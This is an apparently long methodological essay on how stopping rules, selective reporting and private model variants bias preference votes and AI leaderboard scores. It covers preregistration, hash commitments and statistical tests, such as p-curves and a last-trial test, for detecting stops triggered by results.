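**A third vote to settle a disagreement.** Two judges vote on each pair, and a third votes only if they disagree. Suppose 60% of judges would prefer response A. Both judges choose A 36% of the time, both choose B 16% of the time, and they split in the remaining 48%. A wins 60% of the splits, so it gets the majority label

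$$0.36 + 0.48 \times 0.6 = 64.8\%$$

of the time. Three votes on every pair would give exactly the same result, because a third judge can't overturn two who agree. The rule saves 17% of the votes at no cost to the majority label.

The average vote share does change. A's share is 100% when both judges choose it, and either two thirds or one third after a split, which gives

$$0.36 \times 1 + 0.48\left(0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 61.6\%$$

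The rule exaggerates the majority's preference. An even preference stays at 50%, a 40% preference becomes 38.4%, and the distortion never exceeds 3.2 points. The rule has a larger effect on apparent agreement. For pairs with a 40% preference, the recorded votes are unanimous 52% of the time, compared with 28% if three judges had always voted. A developer who keeps only unanimous labels, or gives them extra weight, would treat many divided pairs as clear ones.

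A reward model would estimate the gap between the two responses at 0.47 if trained on the vote shares and at 0.61 if trained on the majority labels, instead of 0.41. Most of the exaggeration therefore comes from reducing several votes to one label, and would remain if three judges voted on every pair.

**Two more votes when A loses.** One judge votes. If A wins, that's the label. If A loses, two more judges vote and the majority decides. With an even preference, A wins the first vote half the time and recovers from a loss a quarter of the time, so it gets the label

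$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 62.5\%$$

of the time. Even a response that only 40% of judges prefer gets 49.6% of the labels.

A quality check could unintentionally have the same effect if it sends labels back for review as "surprising" only when the newer model lost. The labels would then show a gap of 0.51 between responses that people like equally. A reward model trained on them would probably learn to score whatever distinguishes the newer model's responses higher, such as their length or formatting.

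The harm depends on what A stands for. If A is the response on the left of the screen, and the software assigns sides at random, each response benefits half the time. Then a response preferred 60% of the time gets 62.4% of the labels, slightly less than it would get under an ordinary majority of three. Reviewing a random sample of labels, regardless of which response won, would avoid the problem.

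**Stopping at the first result that isn't a tie.** In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a stopping rule for a language model that judges responses. A model writes five responses to a prompt. The judge compares the first with the second, then the winner with the third, and so on through four comparisons, keeping the current leader after any tie. Ties are common because the same model writes all five responses. The rule, described in an appendix, saves computation by ending the search at the first comparison that isn't a tie and taking its winner as the preferred response.

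Stopping at the first decisive comparison loses nothing if the judge makes no mistakes and the responses have only two levels of quality, because the winner must then be one of the better responses. But if all five differ in quality, the search ends after one comparison, and its winner is the best of the five only 40% of the time. The data then contain no information about the other three responses. The statistics that Chen and colleagues publish cover all four comparisons, so they don't show how much would be lost by stopping early.

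People voting repeatedly on one pair of responses could follow the same rule and stop at the first vote that isn't a tie, which would remove the ties from the data. Suppose 24% of judges prefer A, 16% prefer B and 60% see no difference, while for another pair the figures are 6%, 4% and 90%. Both pairs would get a label for A 60% of the time, so a reward model would learn a gap of 0.41 between the two responses in each pair. Counting a tie as half a vote for each side would give gaps of 0.16 and 0.04. Most labels would still favour the response that more judges prefer, but a near-tie would look like a clear preference. Recording the number of ties before each label would preserve most of the information, since the first pair needs 2.5 votes on average and the second needs ten.

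### How many votes a comparison needs

Repeated votes on one pair of responses help to describe that pair. Ranking two models takes votes on many prompts, and Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number. Let $\delta$ be the win rate minus 50%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power,

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+1.28)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

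Detecting a 60% win rate takes about 263 votes, and detecting a 52% win rate takes about 6,600. These figures come from the standard calculation for a sample size fixed in advance. The calculation leaves out ties, so the collector needs more votes than these figures.

Lee applied it to votes from Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard, and from MT-Bench, a fixed set of test prompts. The Arena figures cover only pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. The table gives the margin, which is the size of $\delta$ in percentage points, with the number of votes needed in brackets.

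| | Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 34 | 15 |
| Median margin | 32.1 (26 votes) | 28.5 (32 votes) |
| Margin at the 10th percentile | 8.2 (395 votes) | 4.7 (1,175 votes) |
| Pairs with a margin of 10 points or less | 6 | 3 |
| Median margin among those pairs | 7.2 (506 votes) | 3.7 (1,878 votes) |

Most of these comparisons were easy. Only six on the Arena and three on MT-Bench were difficult, so the figures in the last row are rough. Lee's main conclusion, that an inconclusive comparison often reflects too few votes rather than equal models, doesn't depend on those figures. The ties support this conclusion. Their median share was 11.4% among all the Arena pairs and 21.1% among pairs within 10 points of an even split, so discarding ties removes one of the better signs that a comparison is close.

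Lee also argues that MT-Bench's curated prompts make differences easier to detect. With 50 votes per pair, the typical z-score was higher on MT-Bench (6.6 compared with 3.9), but the margins in the table are smaller on MT-Bench in every row. Lee's explanation is that preferences vary about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on the Arena. However, the same two models almost never receive the same Arena prompt twice, so each prompt's result comes from a single vote, and disagreement between judges looks like a difference between prompts. The evidence that curated prompts help is therefore weak.

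Lee gives another explanation for the large median margins. Comparisons with a clear winner tend to attract more votes, so they're more likely to reach 200. Close pairs therefore probably make up more than six in 34 of all pairs on the Arena. Lee found that the margins didn't shrink as more votes came in, which they would have done if lucky early leads had attracted the votes and inflated the margins.

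Collectors can also stop gathering votes on some types of prompt and concentrate on others. Lee tested a scheme that collects a few screening votes on each type, then collects the rest on the types with the most lopsided early votes. In replays of existing data, it didn't help on the Arena and raised the average power on MT-Bench only from 6.7% to 8.1%. The final test sensibly leaves out the screening votes, but its win rate still applies to prompts chosen for their lopsided results, not to prompts in general.

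### A pilot of 50 votes

To use the formula, the collector needs to know $\delta$, which the votes are meant to measure. Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate it. In the worked example, A wins 56% of 50 votes, so $\delta$ is 0.06 and the formula gives 731 votes.

That precision is misleading. With 28 wins in 50, the ordinary 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 42% to 70%. If the true rate is 70%, fewer than 70 votes would be enough. If it is 50%, no number would be enough, and if it is lower, B is the better model. A pilot of two equal models would be at least this lopsided nearly half the time. Changing one or two votes in the pilot would also greatly change the target.

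| A's wins in the 50-vote pilot | Estimated $\delta$ | Votes the formula recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.02 | 6,575 |
| 27 | 0.04 | 1,644 |
| 28 | 0.06 | 731 |
| 29 | 0.08 | 411 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 263 |

If the true win rate is 53%, a test on 731 votes has 37% power, not 90%. A pilot can also underestimate the margin. Lee suggests that a team whose pilot shows a margin of 5 points or less should consider switching to curated prompts or reporting the comparison as underpowered. If the true win rate is 60%, about 22% of pilots will show a margin that small, and the team would then give up on a question that 263 votes could probably have settled.

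Lee does present pilots as a way to screen comparisons, not as definitive tests, and they screen well when one model is far ahead. For close contests, the collector can avoid the problem by basing the target number of votes on the smallest difference that would matter. If a win rate below 55% wouldn't matter, the target is about 1,050 votes, whatever the pilot result.

### When a leaderboard publishes a score

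Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the models by the resulting scores. The scale follows chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated side.

The original policy from LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site, was to collect votes until a model's rating stabilized and then list the model. Arena's (2026) policy, last updated on April 30, keeps this rule and adds a minimum of 1,000 votes. If "stable" means that the interval around the rating has become narrow enough, the rule resembles a precision target and causes little bias. If it means that the rating appears to have stopped moving, the decision to stop depends more on who is watching.

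A thousand votes against an evenly matched opponent leave a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points in the win rate, or 22 points on Arena's scale. Errors of this size can change a ranking. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If the errors are independent, a gap that large arises by chance more than a quarter of the time.

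Several employees of Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, co-wrote the paper, and the study began after one of those models seemed to appear in too few votes. The paper reports large differences in how often models appeared. On their busiest days between January and March 2025, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the votes, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. Arena's operators had earlier proposed choosing pairs to reduce uncertainty in the ranking as quickly as possible. They replied to the paper that they show the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve visitors' experience.

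That makes the number of votes depend on the results. A model with a lucky start gets more votes, which correct its score, while an unlucky one gets fewer and keeps its low score for longer. In the reverse of the earlier two-vote example, where the second vote comes only after a win, an equally good model's average vote share is 37.5%. The bias works against models that start badly, though it should be far smaller with thousands of votes.

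A model's withdrawal can also depend on its results. The policy that Singh and colleagues describe let the operators retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models, or if more than three providers offered models with strictly better Arena scores at the same price or less. The second condition is outcome-triggered stopping under a declared rule, and it can make permanent a score that was low by chance. The standard error after 3,000 votes is about 6 points, so the distortion is probably a few points at most.

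Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing and that their developers had not been notified, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. Some of the 205 didn't meet the stated conditions for retirement. An inactive model's score comes from older opponents and prompts, which makes it harder to compare with the scores of active models.

### Private variants

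Developers can also test models on the site before release, under code names. LMArena (2025) reports that the site had run more than 300 such evaluations by April 2025. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. A developer could test many variants and publish only the best one's score.

The winner's curse inflates the best score even if the variants are identical. With a standard error of 11 points, about what the two identical copies had, the best of two would be 6 points too high and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. Singh and colleagues also simulated variants that differ in quality. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another, so it gives no reliable figure. At the same standard error, chance alone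 would add about 17 points for ten variants and 21 for twenty, which suggests that much of the simulated gain came from real differences between the variants.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job, and that score inflation from chance disappears as new votes arrive after the release. The statistical point is correct. If a score combines 1,000 private votes with 4,000 public ones, an initial error of 22 points shrinks to about 4. If LMArena drops the private votes, the error disappears immediately.

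New votes don't remove the real advantage of choosing the variant that Arena's visitors like best, and this advantage is larger for a developer with 27 attempts than for one with a single attempt. They also don't help if the public gets a different model from the one on the leaderboard. In a statement reproduced by Willison (April 2025), Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the public version to the leaderboard and changed their policy.

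Singh and colleagues wanted every private score published permanently and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Arena hasn't gone that far, and its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test several variants, subject to the system's capacity, and shares the results with them privately. Arena now marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. LMArena (2025) also began a public log of changes to its methods in September 2025, and releases part of its voting data. Developers disclose considerably less about the data behind their reward models.

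As with repeated benchmark runs, publishing the best of a fixed number of private variants is selection, not stopping. A developer uses a stopping rule when it submits variants one at a time until a score is good enough. Suppose the variants are identical, the standard error is again 11 points, and the developer wants a score at least 15 points above the true one. Half of such developers would reach that score within eight submissions, and 91% would within 27.

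Arena's stopping rules differ between public and private tests. A developer can't end the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. A private test runs until the rating is stable or the developer withdraws the model. Arena shares the results only after collecting enough votes, so a developer who withdraws a model early isn't necessarily reacting to a bad score. But the developer can see each finished result before deciding whether to submit another variant.

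## Writing the stopping rule down in advance

With five looks, 275 votes out of 500 is a win under the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds but not under Pocock's. An evaluator who waits for the votes and then picks whichever rule gives a winner has a Type I error rate above 5%, and readers can't tell from the published numbers that this happened.

A preregistration is a time-stamped record of researchers' hypotheses and their plans for collecting and analyzing data, made before they know the results. It gives outsiders evidence of which stopping rule was in force, so they can check whether the analysis fits that rule. Preregistering a bad test doesn't make it valid.

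### What an entry has to fix

The plan "We will collect about 1,000 votes and test for significance" leaves the stopping rule open. The evaluator could check the count every day, stop at 940 votes or 1,080, and drop votes from judges who seemed careless. A usable entry specifies these choices beforehand, along with what happens if a model crashes, refuses to answer or changes version. The table gives a complete example for a comparison of models A and B by human votes.

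| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | A's win rate is 50% |
| Sampling unit | One vote by one judge on one prompt. No judge or prompt appears twice, and judges can't declare a tie |
| Prompts | A list of 1,300, in a random order fixed before collection |
| Maximum sample | 1,100 votes |
| Looks | After 220, 440, 660, 880 and 1,100 votes |
| Test and threshold | O'Brien–Fleming, two-sided, 5% overall. Stop and declare a difference if either model leads by at least 70 votes at a look. Without such a lead by 1,100 votes, report no significant difference |
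| Exclusions | A script discards votes that took less than five seconds, before they enter the count, and moves to the next prompt. No other exclusions |
| Crashes | Rerun once with the same settings. If only one model fails again, the other gets the vote. If both fail, use the next prompt |
| Refusals | Show them to the judge like any other response |
| Models | Exact version identifiers, full system prompts and all generation settings (attached). If either version changes, stop without declaring a difference and start any new comparison from zero |
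| Extension | None. Later votes need a new registration and don't join this count |
| Interim results | A script checks the lead and reports only "continue" or "stop". The evaluators see the total number of votes but not the split |
| Earlier runs | 80 pilot votes on other prompts, 46 of them for A. These don't count |
| Publication | All votes and the result, within 30 days of stopping, whichever model is ahead |

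If A's true win rate is 55%, this test detects the difference about 90% of the time. An evaluator who can't commit to a maximum sample size could register an anytime-valid test instead.

Suppose A finishes with 584 of the 1,100 votes. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.043, but the stopping rule requires a lead of 70, which takes 585 votes, so the evaluator has to report no significant difference. Without the entry, the developer could publish the 0.043 and leave out the four earlier looks.

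Some of these choices are debatable, such as giving the vote to the other model after a repeated crash. That rule is harsh if the provider's servers caused the crash, but dropping those prompts would help a model that crashes on prompts it would have lost. Either rule is defensible if the evaluator chooses it before knowing which model it favours.

### When the runs come before the registration

Preregistration developed in fields where collecting data is slow and expensive. Rerunning a language model may cost a few cents, so an evaluator can try many versions of a test and register the one that worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) quotes Horton and colleagues, who argue that it is "hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary,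 because the expense of human studies discourages people from trying everything.

To show how much room researchers have to search for a result, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates toward it. The test combined nine models with different prompts, questions, anchors and outlier rules, producing 2,430 versions. Some showed a human-like effect, some showed none, and others showed the reverse. A researcher could report only a few versions that agree and make the finding look robust.

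Researchers using Vaccaro's proposed template for experiments with AI agents have to specify exact model versions, generation settings, full prompts, retry limits and rules for excluding responses. They also have to disclose how many prompts and models they have already tried, and attest that data collection hasn't begun. Vaccaro names optional stopping as one of the practices that inflate false positives, but the paper's description of the template covers sample size mainly under staged designs. In these designs, researchers may use a pilot to set the sample size or difficulty if they write down the decision rule first. For example, they could commit to using harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

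Disclosing the pilots helps readers judge how much searching preceded the result. If a researcher tries fifteen prompts that have no effect, and each has an independent 5% chance of a significant result, there is a 54% chance that at least one looks successful. Registering a successful-looking prompt and testing it on fresh data brings the false positive rate back to 5%. But if the new data come from running the same model on the same items with the same settings, the answers may be mostly the same, and the registered test would largely repeat the pilot.

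A timestamp proves that the plan existed by a certain date, but it can't show whether the evaluator had already run the evaluation. An earlier run may leave no trace outside the evaluator's own computers and the provider's logs. The evaluator can attest that there was no earlier run, but nobody else can verify this from the registration alone. A dishonest evaluator can lie, although Vaccaro argues that a written record makes lying riskier.

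In *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers can discourage evaluators from registering a plan after they have run the evaluation. If reviewers require even small changes to the plan, a finished run no longer matches it. This works best when a new run is expensive, because if runs are cheap, the evaluator can carry out the revised plan already knowing roughly what it will show.

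Testing on data that didn't exist when the evaluator registered the stopping rule is a stronger protection. The data can be new human votes, if an independent platform records when they arrived, or test items written after registration. A public lottery draw can also choose items from a large pool after registration, but an evaluator who has already run the entire pool will still know roughly what to expect.

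### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Researchers can also register a procedure before the model it will run on is released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes this for studies in which a language model labels data. In such studies, a researcher can p-hack by rewording the prompt or changing the settings until the labels support the desired conclusion. Under the protocol, the researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with criteria for eligible future models, and runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

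A registered plan can stay relevant even though models change quickly, because it can specify a class of models instead of a version that will soon be out of date. The criteria for that class have to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. For a researcher registering on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait for the next eligible release would have been 10.3 days.

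Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, models judged whether peer reviews were AI-generated. All 100 reviews were from 2020, before public chatbots were available. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. No one had changed the participants' diets between the two days, and the second day was lower about half the time. A configuration (a prompt with its settings) counted as a successful "hack" if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or at least 53% of the second days as lower in calories.

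The researchers tried eleven configurations on 20 models from four providers. On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks (73.9%) failed for the peer reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) failed for the diaries. The researchers had registered their own experiment on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, was released six days later. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the last model before registration failed on Grok 4.20.

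These rates are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a result that crosses a threshold by luck will often fail to do so again. Random guesses would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. In the paper's results for the diaries, 24% of all usable model and configuration pairs reached the threshold, compared with 27% of those that followed a hack. A hack on one model therefore barely predicted whether the next model would reach the threshold, and many of the hacks were probably noise. Testing on new diaries might have revealed this just as well as testing on a new model. On the peer reviews, 12% of all usable pairs reached the threshold, compared with 26% of those that followed a hack, so some of the tuning seems to have carried over.

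The registration also lets readers examine a departure from the plan. All seven hacks in the confirmatory test came from GPT 5.4, which Thomas and colleagues hadn't listed in the registration. They report this in a footnote and say it has no bearing on the confirmatory analysis. The change of model does determine which hacks they counted, but it doesn't make the protocol look better. With GPT 5.3 Chat, the previous release, all five hacks would have failed on Grok 4.20.

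A researcher can still tune the result by registering the configuration with the strongest effect on the current model, or the one that has worked on the most models so far. In the paper's tests, at least 60% of hacks still failed under these strategies. Restricting the eligible models to one provider reduced the failure rate to as low as 50%, although some of those samples were very small. A researcher can also register many configurations separately and publish only the one that works. Thomas and colleagues note that two registries have relevant safeguards: AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate entries, and the Open Science Framework (OSF) makes entries public after an embargo.

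The protocol also creates a new stopping problem, because each model release is another look. If each model has an independent 27% chance of reproducing the hack, a researcher who can dismiss a disappointing result and wait for the next model has a 61% chance of success within three models. The entry therefore has to make the first eligible model's result final. Thomas and colleagues did this by treating Grok 4.20 as the confirmatory model and the five later ones as follow-ups. Researchers using their template also state when they would abandon a model, such as after too many invalid answers. That rule has to be specific, or the researcher could use it to discard an unwelcome result.

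Besides guarding against false effects, the protocol needs to detect real ones. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create a real effect, a test on the next model detected it about as often as a repeat test on the same model.

### Plans that have to stay secret

Publishing a full test plan could let developers train on the questions or reveal too much detail about dangerous capabilities. Carro and colleagues therefore allow private registration, where only a review board or other trusted third party can see the plan.

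An evaluator can also commit to a plan publicly without revealing it. A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and finding another file that gives the same string is practically impossible. The evaluator publishes the string before the test and the file containing the plan afterwards, so anyone can check that they match. The file should also include a long random number. Otherwise, someone who suspects what the plan contains could hash guesses until one matches.

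An evaluator could seal several plans, open only the one whose test found a difference, and never mention the others. A registry can prevent this by numbering each evaluator's entries and requiring all of them to be opened by a set date.

The stopping rule rarely needs to be secret. A developer can't learn anything about the prompts from a maximum of 1,100 votes and a required lead of 70, so an evaluator can publish the rule and keep only the test items secret. An open voting site is an exception, because a developer who knows when the looks will take place could arrange a burst of votes just before one.

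Interim results should also be hidden from evaluators, because those who see that their model is five votes short will be tempted to reinterpret an exclusion rule or report a problem with the last batch. In the example entry, evaluators learn only whether to continue. If they are told to continue after 880 votes, they can infer that neither model leads by 70, but not which one is ahead.

Hiding only the models' names is weaker than hiding the vote split as well. An evaluator who sees a split of 270 to 230 can't favour a particular model but can still tell that another hundred votes might produce a significant result. Repeated testing would cause as many false positives as it would with the names visible, divided evenly between the models. It is safer to let a script or an independent person see the split and apply the stopping rule.

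### What the protocols and official guidance leave out

*PREP-Eval* has six phases, and registration comes at the end of the third, before data collection. Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to define success in advance, which may include a significance threshold or an acceptable width for the confidence interval. Later, evaluators check that the data follow the planned sampling strategy, and they explain any departures in the final report. But the task lists for planning, data collection and analysis don't include deciding when collection should end, how often anyone will look at the results, or who will see them.

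Even a careful evaluator could register a target interval width as a criterion for success without saying whether collection stops when the interval reaches that width. The protocol also lets evaluators revise the analysis and exclusion criteria after exploring the data, provided they document the changes. The documentation lets readers see what changed, but it doesn't restore the original error rate.

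Government guidance has a similar gap. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on automated tests of language models. The Network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and its advice builds on a NIST draft, AI 800-2. The document recommends using power analysis to choose the number of items, running several trials per item, and recording how many trials the evaluator chose. It doesn't discuss what to do if the evaluator looks at the results before reaching that number.

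The document mentions preregistration only in its glossary, and the main text has no step for registering a plan. The glossary calls preregistration best practice and describes it as approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before gaining access to the model. Drafting the report first is useful because it makes evaluators decide what they would write if the model did badly.

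Some of the Network's practical advice could introduce a stopping rule. It tells evaluators to start with small runs, check that the results are "broadly in the expected range", and alternate between small and larger runs until they are confident the setup works. It also tells them to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This is sensible for finding faults, but an evaluator who keeps debugging until the score looks right is stopping because of the result, and may miss a fault that happens to produce the expected score.

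The Network recommends the usual split between tuning items and final items, which is a partial safeguard. As a starting point, it suggests reserving 20–30% of the items for the final evaluation. For a 500-item benchmark, that is 100 to 150 items, which gives a margin of error of 8 to 10 percentage points for a score near 50%. An evaluator who finds that too imprecise may want to add items after seeing the score, so the entry needs a rule for extensions. The Network also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, which would help an auditor compare the plan with what happened.

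### A registered study that changed along the way

Many evaluators object that their work is exploratory, so they can't know in advance what to test. Vaccaro answers that researchers can explore freely as long as they label the results as exploratory, and Carro and colleagues say much the same. Carro and colleagues also accept that their full protocol is a poor fit for purely exploratory work or very short deadlines. Studies that are partly planned and partly exploratory are harder to handle.

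*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tests whether models score differently on safety benchmarks when they work inside a scaffold, software that controls how a model receives and carries out a task. It compares direct access with three scaffolds, using six models and four benchmarks. Gringras registered the main experiment on OSF, including a margin of 2 percentage points within which two setups would count as equivalent.

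Gringras soon realised that the items registered as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, didn't measure a safety property. Gringras added a proper sycophancy benchmark in an addendum to the registration, kept the original items as a control, and reported the 12,000 evaluations that used them. The amount of protection this addendum gives depends on whether it came before the first results on the new benchmark.

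The main experiment also has two published totals. Gringras gives 62,808 observations on the study's project page, while the October 2026 version of the paper gives 60,112 scored evaluations. The larger figure is exactly 2,617 for each of the 24 combinations of model and setup, as one would expect if every combination used all the items. The smaller figure doesn't divide evenly by 24, so some combinations must have fewer scored answers than others. Unreadable answers could account for some of the difference of 2,696, but readers can't tell from the totals alone whether a registered exclusion rule was applied.

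With either total, the main finding is that one scaffold, which splits a task into parts for separate workers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. The reliability reported for a combined safety score did change. The project page gives 0.000, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and concludes that such scores are unreliable. The paper gives 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, which is too wide to show whether the combined score is useless or very good.

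Gringras didn't register the experiment behind the paper's most striking result, which is that changing the question format alone shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. The main experiment had suggested that the scaffold lowered scores by removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Gringras tested this in a separate experiment with 4,400 new evaluations, and fixed the design before collecting the data. The paper labels this experiment as exploratory throughout, so readers can give it less weight than the registered comparison, but a public registration would have let them verify when Gringras fixed the design.

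Other sciences have more experience with registration. Vaccaro cites psychology studies which found that preregistered research tends to report smaller effects and more null results. Less p-hacking could explain this, but researchers who choose to register may also be more careful in other ways. These comparisons don't measure how often a registered stopping rule was too vague to follow, or how often researchers broke it.

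## Detecting that a result triggered the stop

Outsiders who suspect that a result triggered the stop usually have little evidence, sometimes only a published score and sample size. A file listing every trial in order allows a much stronger test, and the evaluator's own records can settle questions that remain even with that file.

### Traces in published results

The number of votes in a comparison is weak evidence of whether its result triggered the stop. A total that isn't round, such as 517, or totals that vary across one team's comparisons, such as 340, 1,120 and 515, may mean that the team stopped when it liked the result. But votes may also have come in until a deadline, a filter may have removed some afterwards, or the team may have planned larger samples for smaller expected effects. A round total doesn't rule out a stop triggered by the result either, since an evaluator who adds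 100 votes because A has only 270 of the first 500 ends at exactly 600.

Larger effects in smaller samples are another possible sign. A collector who stops at the first significant lead reports a win rate just above the significance threshold, which is higher in small samples. The table compares this threshold with the win rate a careful planner would have in mind when choosing each sample size for 90% power.

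| Votes | Smallest significant share for A | Win rate the planner expects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.0% | 66.2% |
| 500 | 54.6% | 57.2% |
| 1,000 | 53.2% | 55.1% |
| 5,000 | 51.4% | 52.3% |

Both columns approach 50% at nearly the same rate, so a plot of effect against sample size looks much the same for good planning as for optional stopping. Good planning does produce some results below the threshold, about one in ten if the planner's expectations are right, but readers can use that difference only if the team publishes those results.

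Results may also cluster just past the threshold. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of the biomedical literature up to 2025 in which p-values still clustered at 0.05, but also at 0.001. Few people would stop at 0.001, so habits of rounding and reporting probably explain some of the pattern. A preference for publishing significant results removes values above 0.05, which leaves a sharp drop there but doesn't add any values just below.

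That preference is strong. Patra and Jha also cite a comparison in psychology, where 96% of standard articles reported a positive result for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept based on the study plan, before anyone knows the results. Optional stopping could account for part of the gap, but so could unpublished failures, flexible analysis and differences in the hypotheses researchers choose to register.

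### What a p-curve can and cannot reveal

In 2014, Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons proposed the p-curve, the distribution of only the significant p-values, so it doesn't matter how many results above 0.05 went unpublished. If there is no effect and researchers fix their sample sizes in advance, 20% of the significant p-values fall in each band of 0.01. Real effects produce more very small values. Optional stopping produces more values just below 0.05, because a collector who stops as soon as p reaches 0.05 rarely gets a much smaller value.

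The curve tilts more when the collector checks the results more often. A collector who checks after every vote and stops after at least 100 votes will have a p-value between about 0.04 and 0.05, so the p-values clearly pile up just below 0.05. With only two checks, after equal batches, the pile-up almost disappears. The table shows how the significant p-values would divide in four situations.

| p-value | No effect, fixed sample | No effect, two looks | No effect, lowest of five tests | Real effect, fixed sample with 50% power |
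|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 20% | 18% | 22% | 54% |
| 0.01–0.02 | 20% | 20% | 21% | 18% |
| 0.02–0.03 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 0.03–0.04 | 20% | 21% | 19% | 9% |
| 0.04–0.05 | 20% | 21% | 18% | 7% |

The second look raises the false positive rate from 5% to 8.3% but barely tilts the curve of significant p-values. Detecting that tilt with 90% power by counting values above and below 0.025 would take roughly 3,600 significant results. Reporting the lowest p-value from five independent tests produces far more false positives, but it tilts the curve slightly the other way, as a real effect would. A team that did both could therefore produce a nearly flat curve.

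Real effects can also mask false positives. Suppose half of a set of significant results come from real effects tested with 50% power, and half are false positives from two looks at the data. About 36% of the p-values would be below 0.01, and only 14% between 0.04 and 0.05. The curve would correctly suggest that some of the effects are real, but a reader could easily conclude that all of them are.

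Replication Index's *How Bad is P-Curve Really and Why Should We Care?* discusses a set of psychology studies that other researchers had tried to replicate. A p-curve analysis estimated the studies' average power at 91%, but the share of successful replications implied less than 40%. A reader with only the p-curve would have concluded that p-hacking was rare. Ulrich Schimmack, who makes this criticism, promotes a rival method, but the replication results don't depend on either method.

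A steep pile-up of p-values near 0.05 shows that something drew the results toward the threshold, but it can't show that the cause was stopping, since dropping inconvenient observations until p falls below 0.05 has a similar effect. A p-curve also can't be used to judge a single result. The method is poorly suited to AI evaluations because many published scores come without a p-value or even the number of trials.

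### The last-trial test

The order of the trials contains evidence that the totals leave out. A collector who watches each result and stops when the model is doing well will tend to stop just after a success.

Suppose a campaign has $n$ trials and $s$ successes. Assume that the trials are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same results is equally probable, and that the decision to stop ignored the outcomes. The length of the campaign then gives no information about the order. Of all the possible orders, the share with a success in the last position is

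$$P(\text{last trial succeeds} \mid n, s) = \binom{n-1}{s-1} \bigg/ \binom{n}{s} = \frac{s}{n}$$

The last trial therefore succeeds with a probability equal to the share of the campaign's trials that succeeded. One campaign provides little evidence, so a checker adds up these shares across many campaigns and compares the total with the number of campaigns that ended in a success.

Take 20 campaigns, each with a success share of 30%. The expected number of final successes is 20 × 0.3 = 6. If 14 of the campaigns end in a success, the probability of a count at least that high is

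$$\sum_{k=14}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.3^{k}\,0.7^{20-k} \approx 0.0003$$

The campaigns don't need equal shares. For example, three campaigns with shares of 10%, 30% and 80% would add 1.2 to the expected count. The calculation assumes that the campaigns are independent.

Because the test takes each campaign's total as given, it can distinguish stopping from selection. If a developer runs 40 fixed-length campaigns and publishes the 20 with the highest scores, the published scores will be inflated, but the number of campaigns that end in a success will be normal for those totals. A developer who cuts each record off where the score peaked will fail the test.

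A declared sequential rule leaves the same trace as optional stopping. Every campaign under Haldane's rule ends on the failure that completes the planned count, and every comparison that Wald's test decides in A's favour ends on a vote for A. If all 20 campaigns in the example had followed such a rule, all 20 would have ended in the outcome that triggered the stop. Under outcome-blind stopping, the probability of that is about 1 in 30 billion. The test would correctly detect that the outcomes influenced the stop, but it would be a mistake to infer misconduct from this. Only the plan can show whether the evaluator declared the rule beforehand and used an analysis that allows for it.

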